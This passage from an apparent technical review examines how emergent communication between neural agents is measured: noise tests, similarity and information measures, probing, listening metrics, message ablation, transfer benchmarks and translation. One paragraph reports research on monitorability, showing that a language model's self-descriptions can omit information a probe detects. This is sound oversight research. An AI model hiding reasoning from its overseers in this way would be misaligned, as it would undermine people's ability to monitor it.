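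In a further test, the sender described 1,000 pairs of random lists twice, with each list in turn as the target. The most probable symbol changed for more than 99 percent of pairs. Bouchacourt and Baroni took this as a sign that the symbols compare the two inputs rather than express a fixed property of one. That follows if the agents used only a few symbols. But if they used all 100 equally often as names for single inputs, two random lists would share a name in only about one pair in 100, and the symbol would change just as often. Keeping the target and replacing the other input would be more informative, because a name for the target would then stay the same.

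*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* proves that if the receiver must reconstruct the input and can compute any function of the message, an optimal code must group similar inputs. A game in which the receiver picks the target from candidates allows arbitrary codes. In experiments with images of coloured shapes, the variance among images with the same message was 48 percent lower than under random assignment when the receiver reconstructed the image, but only 18 percent lower when it picked from candidates. The codes from the picking game therefore weren't fully arbitrary, but they grouped similar images much less. However, this measure uses distances between inputs, and images can be close for reasons unrelated to what they depict.

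Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, repeated the noise test with a newer vision network and again found that the agents drifted from the input and communicated about noise. They then added a penalty to the training error:

(1 − RSA of sender and receiver) + (1 − RSA of sender and input) + (1 − RSA of receiver and input)

The penalty stopped the drift without making the agents less accurate, but they still did better than chance on noise, so drift can't fully explain that success. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also found that, without the penalty, topographic similarity correlated strongly with how closely the two agents' representations matched (r = 0.84). A change in topographic similarity may therefore partly reflect agreement between the agents, whatever they agree about.

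### Training on altered views

Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tried to remove the shortcut by showing the two agents different versions of the target, each randomly cropped, recoloured and blurred. Describing the exact intensity of some pixels then helps little, because the receiver's copy has different pixels, but a dog in the image is usually still recognisable.

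Their game was also much larger. The agents learned to see from scratch, using 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The sender sent one of 2,048 symbols per game, and the receiver picked from 128 photographs, so guessing would be right 0.8 percent of the time. In some runs the two agents shared a vision network. The noise was images of random pixels, which is a different test from feeding in random lists that bypass the vision network.

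| Training views | Vision network | New photographs | New categories | Noise | Altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Separate | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 1.9% |
| Identical | Shared | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% | 0.9% |
| Altered | Separate | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% | 65.6% |
| Altered | Shared | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% | 64.4% |

The agents trained on identical views were more accurate on new photographs, but they could also communicate about noise, while those trained on altered views fell exactly to chance on it. More direct evidence comes from the last column, where the researchers altered the photographs at test time. The agents trained on identical views failed almost completely, so they had been relying on details that cropping, recolouring or blurring destroys.

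The noise test is less reliable as a general check. Dessì and colleagues also trained the older type of sender, which sees all the candidates. It stayed at chance on noise even without altered views and was right only about 31 percent of the time on photographs, and nobody has explained the difference. The researchers say that passing the test isn't enough to conclude that symbols have meanings people would recognise.

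They therefore compared the symbols with the category labels using normalised mutual information, which is the mutual information divided by the average of the two entropies. The codes from altered views scored 0.58 and 0.56. With identical views, the score was 0.50 when the agents had separate vision networks and indistinguishable from chance when they shared one.

These scores overstate how closely the symbols match human categories. There were about 50,000 test photographs and 2,048 symbols, so each symbol had only about 24 photographs on average. If the agents had assigned all the symbols at random and equally often, a plug-in estimate would still be about 0.51. Dessì and colleagues used a permutation test, so the associations they report as significant are real, but 0.58 is only moderately better than chance and 0.50 is hardly better at all. A second measure, based on how close two categories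 are in a taxonomy, separates the codes more clearly. Photographs with the same symbol scored 0.18 on average with altered views and separate networks, and 0.08 with identical views.

Pictures that shared a symbol often had a common feature that was easy to describe, even when they didn't match a label. The agents used common symbols for birds on branches, dogs indoors and things that glow in the dark. These groups also help to explain how the agents handled categories they had never seen, since a picture of an unfamiliar kind of bird can still show it on a branch.

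### Hidden state, message and label

These experiments involve three different things that are easy to confuse. An agent's hidden state is the set of numbers inside the network. Its message carries some of what those numbers contain, and a label is a person's description of the input. If R is the hidden state from which a sender computes its message M, and F is the labelled property, then

I(M; F) ≤ I(R; F)

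because calculating a message from the hidden state can't add information about the input. The gap between the two sides can be large. A symbol in the game of Dessì and colleagues carries at most 11 bits, while the vision network behind it produces 2,048 numbers. To find out what these contained, the researchers trained a simple classifier on them, a method called probing. For agents trained on altered views, the classifier named the right one of 1,000 categories for about 60 percent of photographs. For agents trained on identical views, it was right less than 5 percent of the time. This supports the claim that those agents had not learned categories better than an RSA score could, although a more powerful classifier might have found more.

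Other agents represent information that their messages leave out. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026), each agent's messages mostly encode its own state, but the receiver's hidden state also comes to encode its partner's state. Someone who read only one agent's messages would miss much of what that agent had learned about the other.

The same gap appears when the messages are in English. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) studied a pair of networks. One describes a language model's hidden state in words, and the other reconstructs the state from the description. A probe could detect from the hidden state whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, but readers of the descriptions recovered little of this information. An informative message may therefore still leave out something important to a person overseeing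 an AI system.

The code in turn influences the hidden state. Ohmer (2021), in *Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games*, found that when a code divides objects by certain attributes, agents learn to represent those attributes more accurately.

Even a hidden state that carries information about a property may not represent it in the usual sense. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats mutual information as only one condition for representation. It also requires that the system can exploit the information and that doing so contributes to the system's behaviour. For a message, the corresponding question is whether the receiver acts on what the message encodes.

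### Brightness or category?

A label can match a symbol well even if the sender doesn't respond to what the label describes. Suppose a sender sees 100 photographs of birds and fish. Most of the birds are in a bright sky and most of the fish in dark water:

| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Bird | 45 | 5 |
| Fish | 5 | 45 |

The sender ignores the animal and sends A for bright pictures and B for dark ones. An analyst who has only the category labels finds that A goes with birds 90 percent of the time. The mutual information between symbol and category is

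1 − H(0.9, 0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits

out of a possible 1. A permutation test would confirm the association. The analyst might conclude that A means "bird" and that the sender is wrong one time in ten. A sender that really did name the animals, with that error rate, would have exactly the same mutual information with the labels.

If the analyst also records brightness, the ten unusual photographs are enough to tell what this sender is doing. All five dark birds get B and all five bright fish get A. In terms of information, the symbol tells us nothing more about the category C once we know the brightness L:

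I(M; C|L) = H(C|L) − H(C|M, L) = 0.47 − 0.47 = 0

For a sender that named the animals without errors, the result would be 0.47 bits.

If every bird were bright and every fish dark, the symbol would have 1 bit of mutual information with each property, and more such data would not show which one the sender tracks. The analyst would have to change one property while holding the other fixed, by darkening a photograph of a bird and, separately, by replacing the bird with a fish at the same brightness. The sender tracks brightness if only the darkening changes the symbol, and the animal if only the replacement does. A sender that uses both properties may respond to either change, so the analyst needs to test all four combinations of animal and brightness.

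This distinguishes between two properties but doesn't rule out a third that the analyst hasn't considered. For example, darkening a photograph may also lower its contrast, and the sender could be responding to the change in contrast. Similarly, Dessì and colleagues changed the cropping, colour and sharpness of their photographs together, so their results show that the agents relied on fine visual detail but not which kind.

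### Treating hidden states as messages

If messages leave out much of what agents represent, it makes sense to apply the same measures to the agents' hidden states. In *Representations as Language*, Conklin and Smith (2024) did this for transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They trained small transformers to translate sentences into formal expressions, such as database queries, and treated the mapping from words to hidden states as a language.

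Hidden states are continuous, so they first need converting into symbols. Conklin and Smith divided the range of each dimension into intervals of equal width and used the interval as the symbol. They calculated the entropy of each dimension with the Miller–Madow correction, averaged over all dimensions, and scaled the result so that 1 means that every interval is equally common. If Y is the hidden state and the label is, say, the word being processed, the main measures are

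information = H(Y)

variation = H(Y|label), averaged over the labels

regularity = information − variation

A fourth measure, disentanglement, compares the distribution of hidden states for one label with the distribution for all the others.

At the end of training on database queries, information was 0.953 and variation for words was 0.900, which leaves a regularity of only 0.053. The word being processed explained little of the variety within single dimensions. Regularity for words rose early, while the network was learning the training data. During the much longer second phase, hidden states became more compressed and reflected more about pairs of neighbouring words. Performance on new kinds of sentences began to improve only in this second phase.

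Across ten runs, networks whose hidden states separated word pairs more clearly did better on these new sentences (r = 0.65). With so few runs and an average accuracy of 7.6 percent, the correlation is a weak basis for predicting which networks will generalise.

The method can also miss information that dimensions carry only in combination. If an object's colour depends on whether two dimensions have the same sign, regularity can be zero, because each dimension alone may carry no information about colour, as in the parity code. Conklin and Smith acknowledge that averaging over single dimensions limits what the method can find.

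Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), developed the measures further, and Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied a new version to large language models. It considers all dimensions together:

1. Scale every hidden state to the same length, so that only its direction matters.
2. Choose a set of random directions, and divide each hidden state among them, with more weight on those closest to it.
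3. Average the weights over all hidden states and calculate the entropy of the result.

In the example with two dimensions, this method can detect colour because the states for red and blue point in different directions.

Conklin and colleagues estimated how much information hidden states carry about the preceding text and about the following text. In a model with 7 billion parameters, both increased at first, and then information about the preceding text fell while information about the following text did not. Across 47 models, the ratio of information about the following text to information about the preceding text correlated with scores on six benchmarks (r = 0.52). The researchers claim only to estimate the hidden states' entropy for a fixed sample of text, so that models can be compared, and not to measure its true value.

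Information about human preferences was a better predictor (r = 0.76). Conklin and colleagues measured it from pairs of answers in which people had marked the one they preferred. But preferred answers may also differ from rejected ones in length or style, so a model's representations could have high mutual information with the label even if they encoded an answer's length rather than what people prefer. Ruling this out would require comparing answers of equal length, just as one would compare birds and fish of equal brightness.

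## Does the receiver use what the message encodes?

A message may encode the category of a photograph, or its brightness, and still have no effect on anyone. The sender would then show positive signaling, but the receiver would not show positive listening. Lowe and colleagues define an agent as listening if, for some message m from another agent,

‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

where π(o, m) is the agent's behaviour when it observes o and receives m, and 0 is an input of all zeros in place of the message.

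In a simple signaling game, success is good evidence that the message encodes information and that the receiver uses it, since the receiver has no other information to act on. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) points out that success is weaker evidence in richer environments, where agents can also do fairly well without communicating. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures in use and found only one explicitly designed to detect whether the receiver uses the messages.

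### Three measures

That measure, instantaneous coordination, comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, as does a measure of signaling called speaker consistency. In the version that Lowe and colleagues use, speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

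SC = Σₐ Σₘ p(a, m) log₂ [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))]

Here p(a, m) is the share of games in which the agent sends m and then takes action a. Instantaneous coordination (IC) has the same formula, except that a is the other agent's action.

Both measures rely on observed frequencies. The causal influence of communication (CIC), which Lowe and colleagues proposed, relies on intervention. The experimenter stops each game before the listener acts, feeds it every possible message in turn, and records how its action probabilities change:

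CIC = average over games of Σₘ Σₐ p(m) π(a|o, m) log₂ [π(a|o, m) / p(a|o)]

where p(a|o) = Σₘ p(m) π(a|o, m) is the listener's average behaviour in that game.

Suppose a sign that both agents can see points left or right with equal probability, and each agent scores by going where it points. The sender sends A before going left and B before going right. The listener follows the sign and ignores the message. Only two combinations of message and sender's action occur, each half the time, so

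SC = 2 × (1/2) log₂ [(1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2)] = 1 bit

Causal influence (CIC) is 0 here. When the sign points left, the listener goes left whether it receives A or B, so π(left|o, A), π(left|o, B) and their equally weighted average, p(left|o), are all 1, and the logarithms are all zero. The same happens when the sign points right.

Instantaneous coordination is 1 bit here because the sign determines both the message and the listener's action. When both agents can see the same thing, a positive value does not prove that the listener uses the message, although Lowe and colleagues list it as sufficient evidence of listening.

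The measure can also miss real listening. Lowe and colleagues show this with an example that reduces to two actions. The sender picks left or right at random and announces it truthfully. The listener gets a higher payoff for going the same way in half the rounds and the opposite way in the other half. It needs the message in every round, but over all rounds it goes left equally often after either message.

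| Listener | SC | IC | CIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the sign and ignores the message | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Matches or avoids the sender, depending on payoffs | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Lowe and colleagues take the weights p(m) from the sender's message probabilities in each game. Under greedy decoding, the sender has only one possible message per game, so CIC would be zero even for a listener that followed every message. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* describes a high CIC as both necessary and sufficient for positive listening, but with these weights it is necessary only if the sender could send more than one message in the same game. Weighting each message by its frequency over all games avoids this problem.

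An average over many steps can also hide rare listening. Jaques and colleagues trained agents to gather apples in a shared environment and gave them extra reward for influencing one another through messages. An agent's influence exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 percent of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high only when the researchers restricted the analysis to steps with at least average influence. Because these agents had memory, the researchers had to hold the listener's internal state fixed as well as its view. Otherwise an earlier event could have affected both the message and the action.

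### Messages that predict actions but change nothing

Lowe and colleagues tried these measures on matrix games, in which each agent has a table giving its reward for every combination of actions. Two agents saw both tables, sent each other one symbol in turn, and then acted at the same time. They had two, four or eight actions and four, six or ten symbols, and their interests were only partly aligned.

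The agents didn't learn to communicate when the payoffs were the same in every round. When the payoffs changed each round, speaker consistency rose to 0.19 in the game with two actions, compared with 0.001 for random messages. (The maximum is 0.69, since the values are in nats, judging by the entropies reported with them.) A plot of one pair's messages and actions showed an agent clearly announcing its next move.

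The messages had almost no effect on the other agent's actions. The published values for causal influence of communication (CIC) have a minimum of ln M for M symbols instead of zero, so only the excess over ln M indicates influence. This excess averaged 0.022 with two actions, 0.005 with four and almost zero with eight. Senders still varied their messages considerably within a game, so the low values can't be explained by senders always choosing their most probable message.

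Messages that have little influence after training may still have mattered earlier. To test this, Lowe and colleagues trained new agents while replacing every message with a random symbol before the other agent saw it. Speaker consistency was about the same in these runs, even though the original messages could not affect the other agent.

| Training | Two actions | Four actions | Eight actions |
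|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random symbols delivered | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The reward hardly changed either. With two actions it was 1.43 in normal training and 1.42 with random symbols.

The last two rows suggest that the cause is a shared hidden layer. Each agent had one network, whose final hidden layer fed two output layers, one for actions and one for messages. For the agent to choose good actions, that hidden layer must make situations that call for different actions easy to separate. The message output uses the same layer, so even with random weights it tends to produce different symbols for different actions. Lowe and colleagues plotted the hidden layer and saw the situations grouped by action, but found no such grouping in a separate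 message network.

With separate networks, speaker consistency nearly disappeared for two and eight actions, but with four actions it was still 0.12, compared with 0.008 for random messages. They therefore overstate the result when they write that it "completely disappears". Some correlation is unsurprising, since both networks see the same payoffs.

The listener had little reason to use the messages. When Lowe and colleagues trained classifiers to predict an agent's action, leaving out its message didn't significantly lower their accuracy, because the payoffs already contained the relevant information. Unused messages are therefore unusually easy to find in this game. Lowe and colleagues say the failure could occur wherever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design, but they don't claim that it often does.

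Ignoring messages can be a stable outcome even when communication would help, as with Capone's collapsed codes. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this can happen when the task has a single best policy without messages. To counter this, they added one training term that rewards varied, informative messages and another that rewards the listener for reacting to them. They warn that most ways of reacting to messages are actively unhelpful.

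Positive listening is a weak requirement, because a listener that responds wildly to meaningless symbols would meet it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) also calls it relatively weak and adds a stricter version. The survey *Emergent Language* uses an even weaker requirement, which counts an agent as listening if it processes a message and then disregards it.

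### Removing, shuffling and substituting messages

To find out whether a receiver makes good use of messages, experimenters interfere with the channel and measure how well the agents do.

| Test | What a change in the result shows | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Train new agents without a channel | The channel helps agents learn or do the task | The new agents may solve the task in another way |
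| Silence the channel of trained agents | The receiver depends on its usual input | Silence may be unfamiliar |
| Shuffle messages among rounds | The receiver relies on messages that fit the situation | Wrong messages can do more harm than none |
| Substitute one message for another | The receiver responds to the difference between the two | The new message may be unfamiliar, or contradict what the receiver sees |

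Lowe and colleagues advise against relying on the seemingly most direct test, silencing the channel, because neural networks can fail on inputs unlike those in their training even if the missing messages contained nothing useful. Suppose a network receives A as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1), and either input adds 5 to its score for going left. The two messages have identical effects, but replacing them with (0, 0) removes the 5 and may send the network right. If performance then fell, an experimenter might conclude that the agents had been communicating. The formal definition of positive listening has the same weakness, since it compares real messages with an input of zeros.

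Shuffling would correctly show no effect on this network, because all the messages it receives are familiar. Shuffling also showed that the receiver in the number-guessing game ignored informative messages. But when shuffling does lower accuracy, the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Suppose a receiver choosing between two options could be right 80 percent of the time from its own view, but has learned to follow messages that are always right. Shuffled messages are right half the time, so accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent, although the messages added only 20 points to what the receiver could achieve without them. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), which shuffles messages among agents that plan paths around one another, similarly distinguishes what trained agents rely on, which such tests measure, from how well the agents would do if retrained without it.

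Substituting symbols can show which part of a message the receiver uses for which judgement. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, Kaszyński (2026) trained senders to describe videos of a ball that slides down a ramp and bounces. The receiver had to judge which of two balls was more elastic and which had more friction. In codes where each of the two symbols corresponded to a different property, blanking a symbol lowered accuracy on its property by about 15 percent and on the other property by less than 3 percent. A blank is an unfamiliar input here too and might confuse the receiver, but general confusion would probably have harmed both judgements.

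Familiar symbols can also mislead a receiver if they come from another code. In the game studied in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, each agent has to act on its partner's private state, which has three possible values. One symbol from its own partner raised the receiver's probability for the correct state from 0.33 to 0.80. The researchers also paired receivers with senders from other training runs, in 90 combinations. The average gain was almost zero, and in 51 combinations the receivers did worse than with no message. They responded to the symbols but interpreted them by the code they had learned with their own partners. An experimenter who tested a receiver only with such messages could easily conclude that it had never learned to use any.

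Two agents can use each other's messages successfully without using signals in the same way. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, agents take turns as sender and receiver. Pairs earned the maximum reward even though, about half the time on average, an agent would have used its partner's signal differently if it had been the sender. These populations couldn't return to optimal play after a third agent joined, whereas populations with shared interpretations recovered after a new agent joined.

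### Listening only when it helps

*Emergent Language in Open-Ended Environments* (Wolff, Mayer and colleagues, 2024) applies several of these tests to games in which agents need messages only some of the time. In a version of Pong, two agents that can't see each other have to keep two balls from getting past them. In Collectors, they have to reach targets before a countdown ends. Sometimes one agent can manage alone, but at other times they have to agree on who goes where. In Pong, agents without a communication channel levelled off at a reward of about 25, while agents with one passed 100.

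During training, the researchers tracked saliency, which measures how strongly a small change in an input would change the output:

Sᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|

where xᵢ is one number in the received message and F is the network's output for its action. The share of steps with a highly salient message rose along with performance. This is cheap to calculate, but it was less clear for longer messages, and the researchers recommend it only for exploration.

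After training, the researchers replaced the message at each step with every alternative symbol and recorded the largest change in the agent's action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. This sensitivity to the message came in spikes. To test whether messages mattered most during the spikes, they replaced messages with noise only at steps above a sensitivity threshold, only at steps below it, or at every step. The table gives the average length of an episode, which ends when the agents miss a ball or target.

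| Game and message length | No noise | Noise at low-sensitivity steps | Noise at high-sensitivity steps | Noise at all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, one symbol | 844 | 803 | 444 | 460 |
| Pong, three symbols | 876 | 846 | 379 | 437 |
| Collectors, one symbol | 231 | 256 | 47 | 47 |
| Collectors, four symbols | 99 | 85 | 83 | 76 |

In the first three rows, nearly all the damage came from noise at the sensitive steps. This is strong evidence that the agents relied on messages at those steps and hardly at all otherwise. The last row doesn't show this pattern. Its agents also played worst to begin with, and noise affected them comparatively little.

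Wolff and colleagues used diagnostic classifiers to test what the messages encoded. From the messages alone, a classifier could tell which Pong player was higher up 68 to 72 percent of the time. In Collectors, a classifier predicted which target each agent would be heading for five steps later with 66 to 79 percent accuracy. Accuracy rose to between 88 and 96 percent when the classifier was given everything one agent could see, including the messages. A classifier with the same view but no messages would have shown how much the messages added.

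Wolff and colleagues conclude that agents produce meaningful messages, and act on them, only when they can't succeed without coordination. The noise test supports the claim that agents act on messages only then, but the claim about producing them is less certain because the researchers trained the classifiers only on high-sensitivity steps. Messages at other steps may have been just as informative but unused, as in the matrix games.

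*Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across tasks. Removing messages without retraining the agents lowered accuracy on reasoning problems by 5 to 13 points when the messages were an agent's only access to another agent's solution. In grid games where each agent could already see what it needed, removing messages made no clear difference.

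### A battery of tests for one code

The game in which agents act on each other's private states also has a context, a number that an agent needs for its own actions but that its partner doesn't need to know. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* sets out four tests of whether messages are about the sender's state and whether the receiver needs them:

1. Once the sender's state is known, the message should carry less than 0.01 bits about the sender's context.
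2. The message should carry more than 100 times as much information about the sender's state as about the partner's.
3. Changing the sender's state while holding everything else fixed should usually change its most common message, and changing the partner's state should not.
4. Replacing incoming messages with silence should lower performance.

The first two tests concern signaling and use plug-in estimates, so their thresholds depend on sample size. A perfect code for three equally likely states carries 1.58 bits about the sender's state and none about the partner's. But with seven symbols in use and 500 observations, the estimate for the partner's state would be biased upward by about 0.017 bits. The ratio of the two estimates would then be around 90, and a perfect code would fail. The evaluation used 10,000 episodes, which brings the bias below 0.001 bits.

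The third test, like darkening a photograph of a bird, also rules out that the messages track something merely correlated with the sender's state.

Only the fourth test involves the receiver. Silence is one of the seven symbols, and the agents had used it in training, which answers much of Lowe and colleagues' objection to blank inputs. Without messages, accuracy on the partner's state fell from 91 to 33 percent, the rate expected from guessing among three states. The paper treats this as a check that the code works, since the agents have no other way by design to learn a partner's state. Average accuracy over both kinds of action fell only from 94 to 65 percent, because agents could act on their own states equally well without messages.

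## Does entropy predict how well a code transfers or translates?

Interfering with messages requires access to the agents. Someone who has only a file of messages can instead train a language model on them or try to translate them into English. Both take hours or days of computing, while entropy takes seconds to calculate, so entropy would save time if it predicted the results.

### Pretraining on an emergent code

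Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, introduced a benchmark that measures how much a language model benefits from seeing an emergent code before it learns a human language:

1. Train a small language model, with about 65 million parameters, to predict the next symbol in 15 million symbols of the code.
2. Reset the layers that hold what the model has learned about individual symbols, and keep the rest.
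3. Train a copy on 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of a human language.
4. Test it on new text in that language by calculating the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for ten languages, including Basque, Japanese and Urdu, and average the results.

A lower score is better. Step 2 prevents the model from carrying over vocabulary, so it can transfer only general abilities, such as using earlier tokens to predict later ones.

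| Pretraining text | Score (nats) |
|---|---|
| Chinese, the best human language tested | 5.18 |
| Hindi, the worst human language tested | 5.25 |
| Six emergent codes | 5.30 to 5.38 |
| Artificial nested brackets | 5.34 to 5.36 |
| None | 5.43 |
| Uniformly random tokens | 5.50 |

Pretraining on Chinese raised the typical probability of the correct next token by about 28 percent compared with no pretraining, and pretraining on the emergent codes raised it by 5 to 14 percent. The scores also correlated negatively with how well pretrained models learned to translate English into French (between −0.75 and −0.84 in three set-ups). But in the set-up with the least translation data, pretraining on five of the six emergent codes led to worse translations than no pretraining.

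The benchmark uses only the messages, so it can't distinguish the positional code for eight objects from the parity code. If the objects are equally common, both codes are sequences of coin flips, much like the random tokens in the last row. Boldt and Mortensen point out that, for this reason, a perfectly compositional code for evenly distributed attributes could be very poor pretraining data, even though it is easy to read.

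### Comparing 73 corpora

*ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) collects 73 corpora from signaling, navigation and conversation games to compare codes from different experiments. The corpora don't record what the messages were about, which rules out measures such as topographic similarity. Their unigram entropy ranges from 0.36 to 6.60 bits, with a median of 2.80. Unigram entropy is measured over single symbols, so it can be lower than the entropy of whole messages. The positional code, for example, has 1 bit per symbol but 3 bits per message.

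Small alphabets explain many of the low entropy values. Half of the corpora use ten symbols or fewer, which limits their unigram entropy to 3.32 bits. File format also affects entropy. Two codes from the same type of game, trained on different photographs, have entropies of 1.40 and 6.60 bits, but the first corpus pads short messages with repeated end symbols, which probably accounts for part of the gap.

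Corpora with higher entropy had better benchmark scores, and the one with 6.60 bits had the best score. The worst-scoring corpus came from a navigation game in which messages mostly repeated the same two symbols, although the agents succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Corpus size may also have affected the scores. The median corpus has 110,000 symbols, so the benchmark repeats it about 136 times to reach 15 million.

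### Searching for better codes

In *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, Boldt and Mortensen trained their own agents, so they could generate as much text as they needed. They used a signaling game in which the receiver picks the target from several candidates, and varied ten settings, including alphabet size, message length and learning rate. A search algorithm divided the settings it had tried into good and bad ones by their benchmark scores, then picked new settings that resembled the good ones more than the bad ones. To save time, they tested only on Danish, because the score on Danish predicts over 95 percent of the variation in the full score.

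After four such searches, with 1,171 runs in total, the three best codes outperformed the Hindi corpus and all the earlier emergent codes in the comparison, but they did much worse than the other human languages.

A search that favours good settings distorts the apparent relationship between entropy and score, so the researchers also did 411 runs with randomly drawn settings. In these runs, the correlation between unigram entropy and score was −0.57. Lower scores are better, so codes with higher entropy tended to transfer better. Entropy accounted for about a third of the variation in scores. The agents' accuracy in the game had a weaker correlation with the score, −0.40.

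These figures, together with the earlier correlation of 0.57 between accuracy and entropy, imply that the correlation between accuracy and score would be only about −0.11 with entropy held fixed. With accuracy held fixed, the correlation between entropy and score would still be about −0.45. Accuracy therefore seems to correlate with score mainly because agents that play better also tend to use more varied symbols. This doesn't show that entropy itself improves transfer, because a setting such as alphabet size could affect both.

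### Why low entropy limits transfer

None of the emergent or human corpora combined low entropy with a good score. Boldt and Mortensen plotted entropy against score, drew a line marking the best score at each level of entropy, and suggested that this line may be a hard limit. They acknowledge that confirming this would take more theory and experiments.

A simple inequality makes some limit plausible. The total entropy of N symbols can't exceed N times the unigram entropy:

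H(S₁, …, S_N) ≤ N × H(S)

Fifteen million symbols can hold at most 42 million bits at 2.8 bits per symbol, and at most 165 million at 11 bits per symbol. Lower-entropy text therefore has less room for patterns that a model could learn from. But this upper bound doesn't show how much information a model needs, so it can't explain where the threshold is.

The Hindi corpus is a useful test because its entropy is only about 7 bits, compared with about 11 for other human languages. Its poor score fits the trend, but seems to result from how the text was split into tokens. When Boldt and Mortensen encoded the same text in three languages, it took 470,000 tokens in Chinese, 900,000 in French and 2.1 million in Hindi. A given number of Hindi tokens therefore holds less than half as much text as the same number of French tokens. When tokens were built from characters instead of bytes, the three languages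 needed similar numbers of tokens and had almost identical scores, although this was because the Chinese and French scores got worse.

Unigram entropy therefore depends on the choice of units, a problem that also came up in the dispute over the Indus script.

### Why high entropy isn't enough

Since entropy takes much less computation than the benchmark score, Boldt and Mortensen also ran a search that maximised entropy directly. The three codes with the highest entropy did about as well as the best earlier emergent code, but significantly worse than the codes from the search that optimised the score. The entropy search had fewer runs and varied only the number of candidates the receiver chose from, so the comparison isn't quite even. Still, the researchers warn that there may be trivial ways to raise entropy without improving transfer.

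The uniformly random tokens in the first benchmark have the highest possible unigram entropy for their vocabulary, yet pretraining on them was worse than no pretraining. Earlier tokens in such a text don't help predict later ones, so a model may learn to ignore context and then have to unlearn this.

Boldt and Mortensen found a milder version of this with artificial languages, such as ones whose words were drawn independently from a Zipf-like distribution. These often scored worse than emergent and human languages with similar entropy. The researchers link this to the claim that agents minimise entropy, since emergent codes tended to have little more entropy than their scores seemed to require.

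Low entropy is therefore a fairly good sign that a code will transfer poorly, but high entropy doesn't ensure that it will transfer well. Boldt and Mortensen recommend using entropy to discard unpromising codes before running the full benchmark.

### Translation without a dictionary

Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, translated emergent messages into English without parallel data, which means that they never gave the translator a message paired with an English sentence. Their agents played a game with photographs of everyday scenes, each of which had five captions written by people. The agents didn't see the captions. The sender described a photograph with six symbols from an alphabet of 64, followed by an end symbol, and the receiver had to find it among ten. The game had four versions, which differed in how the researchers chose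 the other nine photographs:

- **Random:** any photographs.
- **Inter-category:** photographs from nine different categories, none of them the target's.
- **Supercategory:** photographs from the same broad group, such as a cow when the target is a giraffe.
- **Category:** photographs of the same kind of thing, such as other giraffes.

The translator was a language model that had already learned English. The researchers trained it further on two separate collections, the messages and the captions, using two tasks. In denoising, the model restores a message or caption after some of its words are removed or reordered. In back-translation, it translates a message into English and back, or a caption into the agents' language and back, and learns to recover the original.

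A round trip can succeed even when the English is wrong. For the eight objects, any one-to-one pairing of messages with English names such as "small red circle" allows a perfect round trip, and if the objects are equally common, a translator can't tell from the two collections which pairing is correct. In real captions, some subjects and word combinations are much more common than others, and a translator can use these differences to match the two languages.

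The table shows the results, with messages from untrained agents for comparison. BLEU measures how many words and runs of words a translation shares with a reference text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each translation's BLEU score is its highest against any of the photograph's five captions. The CLIP score measures how well a text fits a photograph, using a network trained to match the two.

| | Category | Supercategory | Random | Inter-category | Untrained agents |
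|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game accuracy, ten candidates | 70.5% | 77.4% | 80.2% | 78.4% | 13.6% |
| Share of alphabet used | 56% | 73% | 68% | 66% | 100% |
| Message entropy (bits) | 6.78 | 9.27 | 7.79 | 7.71 | 14.34 |
| BLEU | 7.41 | 6.08 | 6.85 | 9.21 | 0.07 |
| CLIP score | 0.180 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 0.151 |

Levy and colleagues suggest that larger vocabularies and higher entropy may make translation harder. The supercategory codes fit this, since they have the highest entropy of the trained codes and the lowest BLEU score. But the random and inter-category codes have almost the same entropy, yet their BLEU scores are 6.85 and 9.21. Across the four games, the correlation between average entropy and average BLEU is about −0.51, which could easily arise by chance with four points. Also, the entropies come from five codes per game, but the translation scores come from only three.

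Translation from English into the codes follows entropy more closely. BLEU was 39.3 for the category codes and 14.6 for the supercategory codes. But the higher score may only mean that repetitive messages are easier to guess. One category message consists of the same symbol six times, and a translator that overused that symbol would often match part of the correct message.

If the suggestion is right, entropy has opposite effects on translation and on transfer. Both effects are possible, partly because the translation study measured the entropy of whole messages, while the benchmark studies measured the entropy of single symbols. The tasks also have different requirements, since transfer needs varied patterns and translation needs patterns that match those of English. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) argues that translation without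 parallel data may be feasible if the communication system is complex enough. More structure could help by ruling out wrong translations, but a code with higher entropy isn't necessarily more structured.

### What a fluent translation proves

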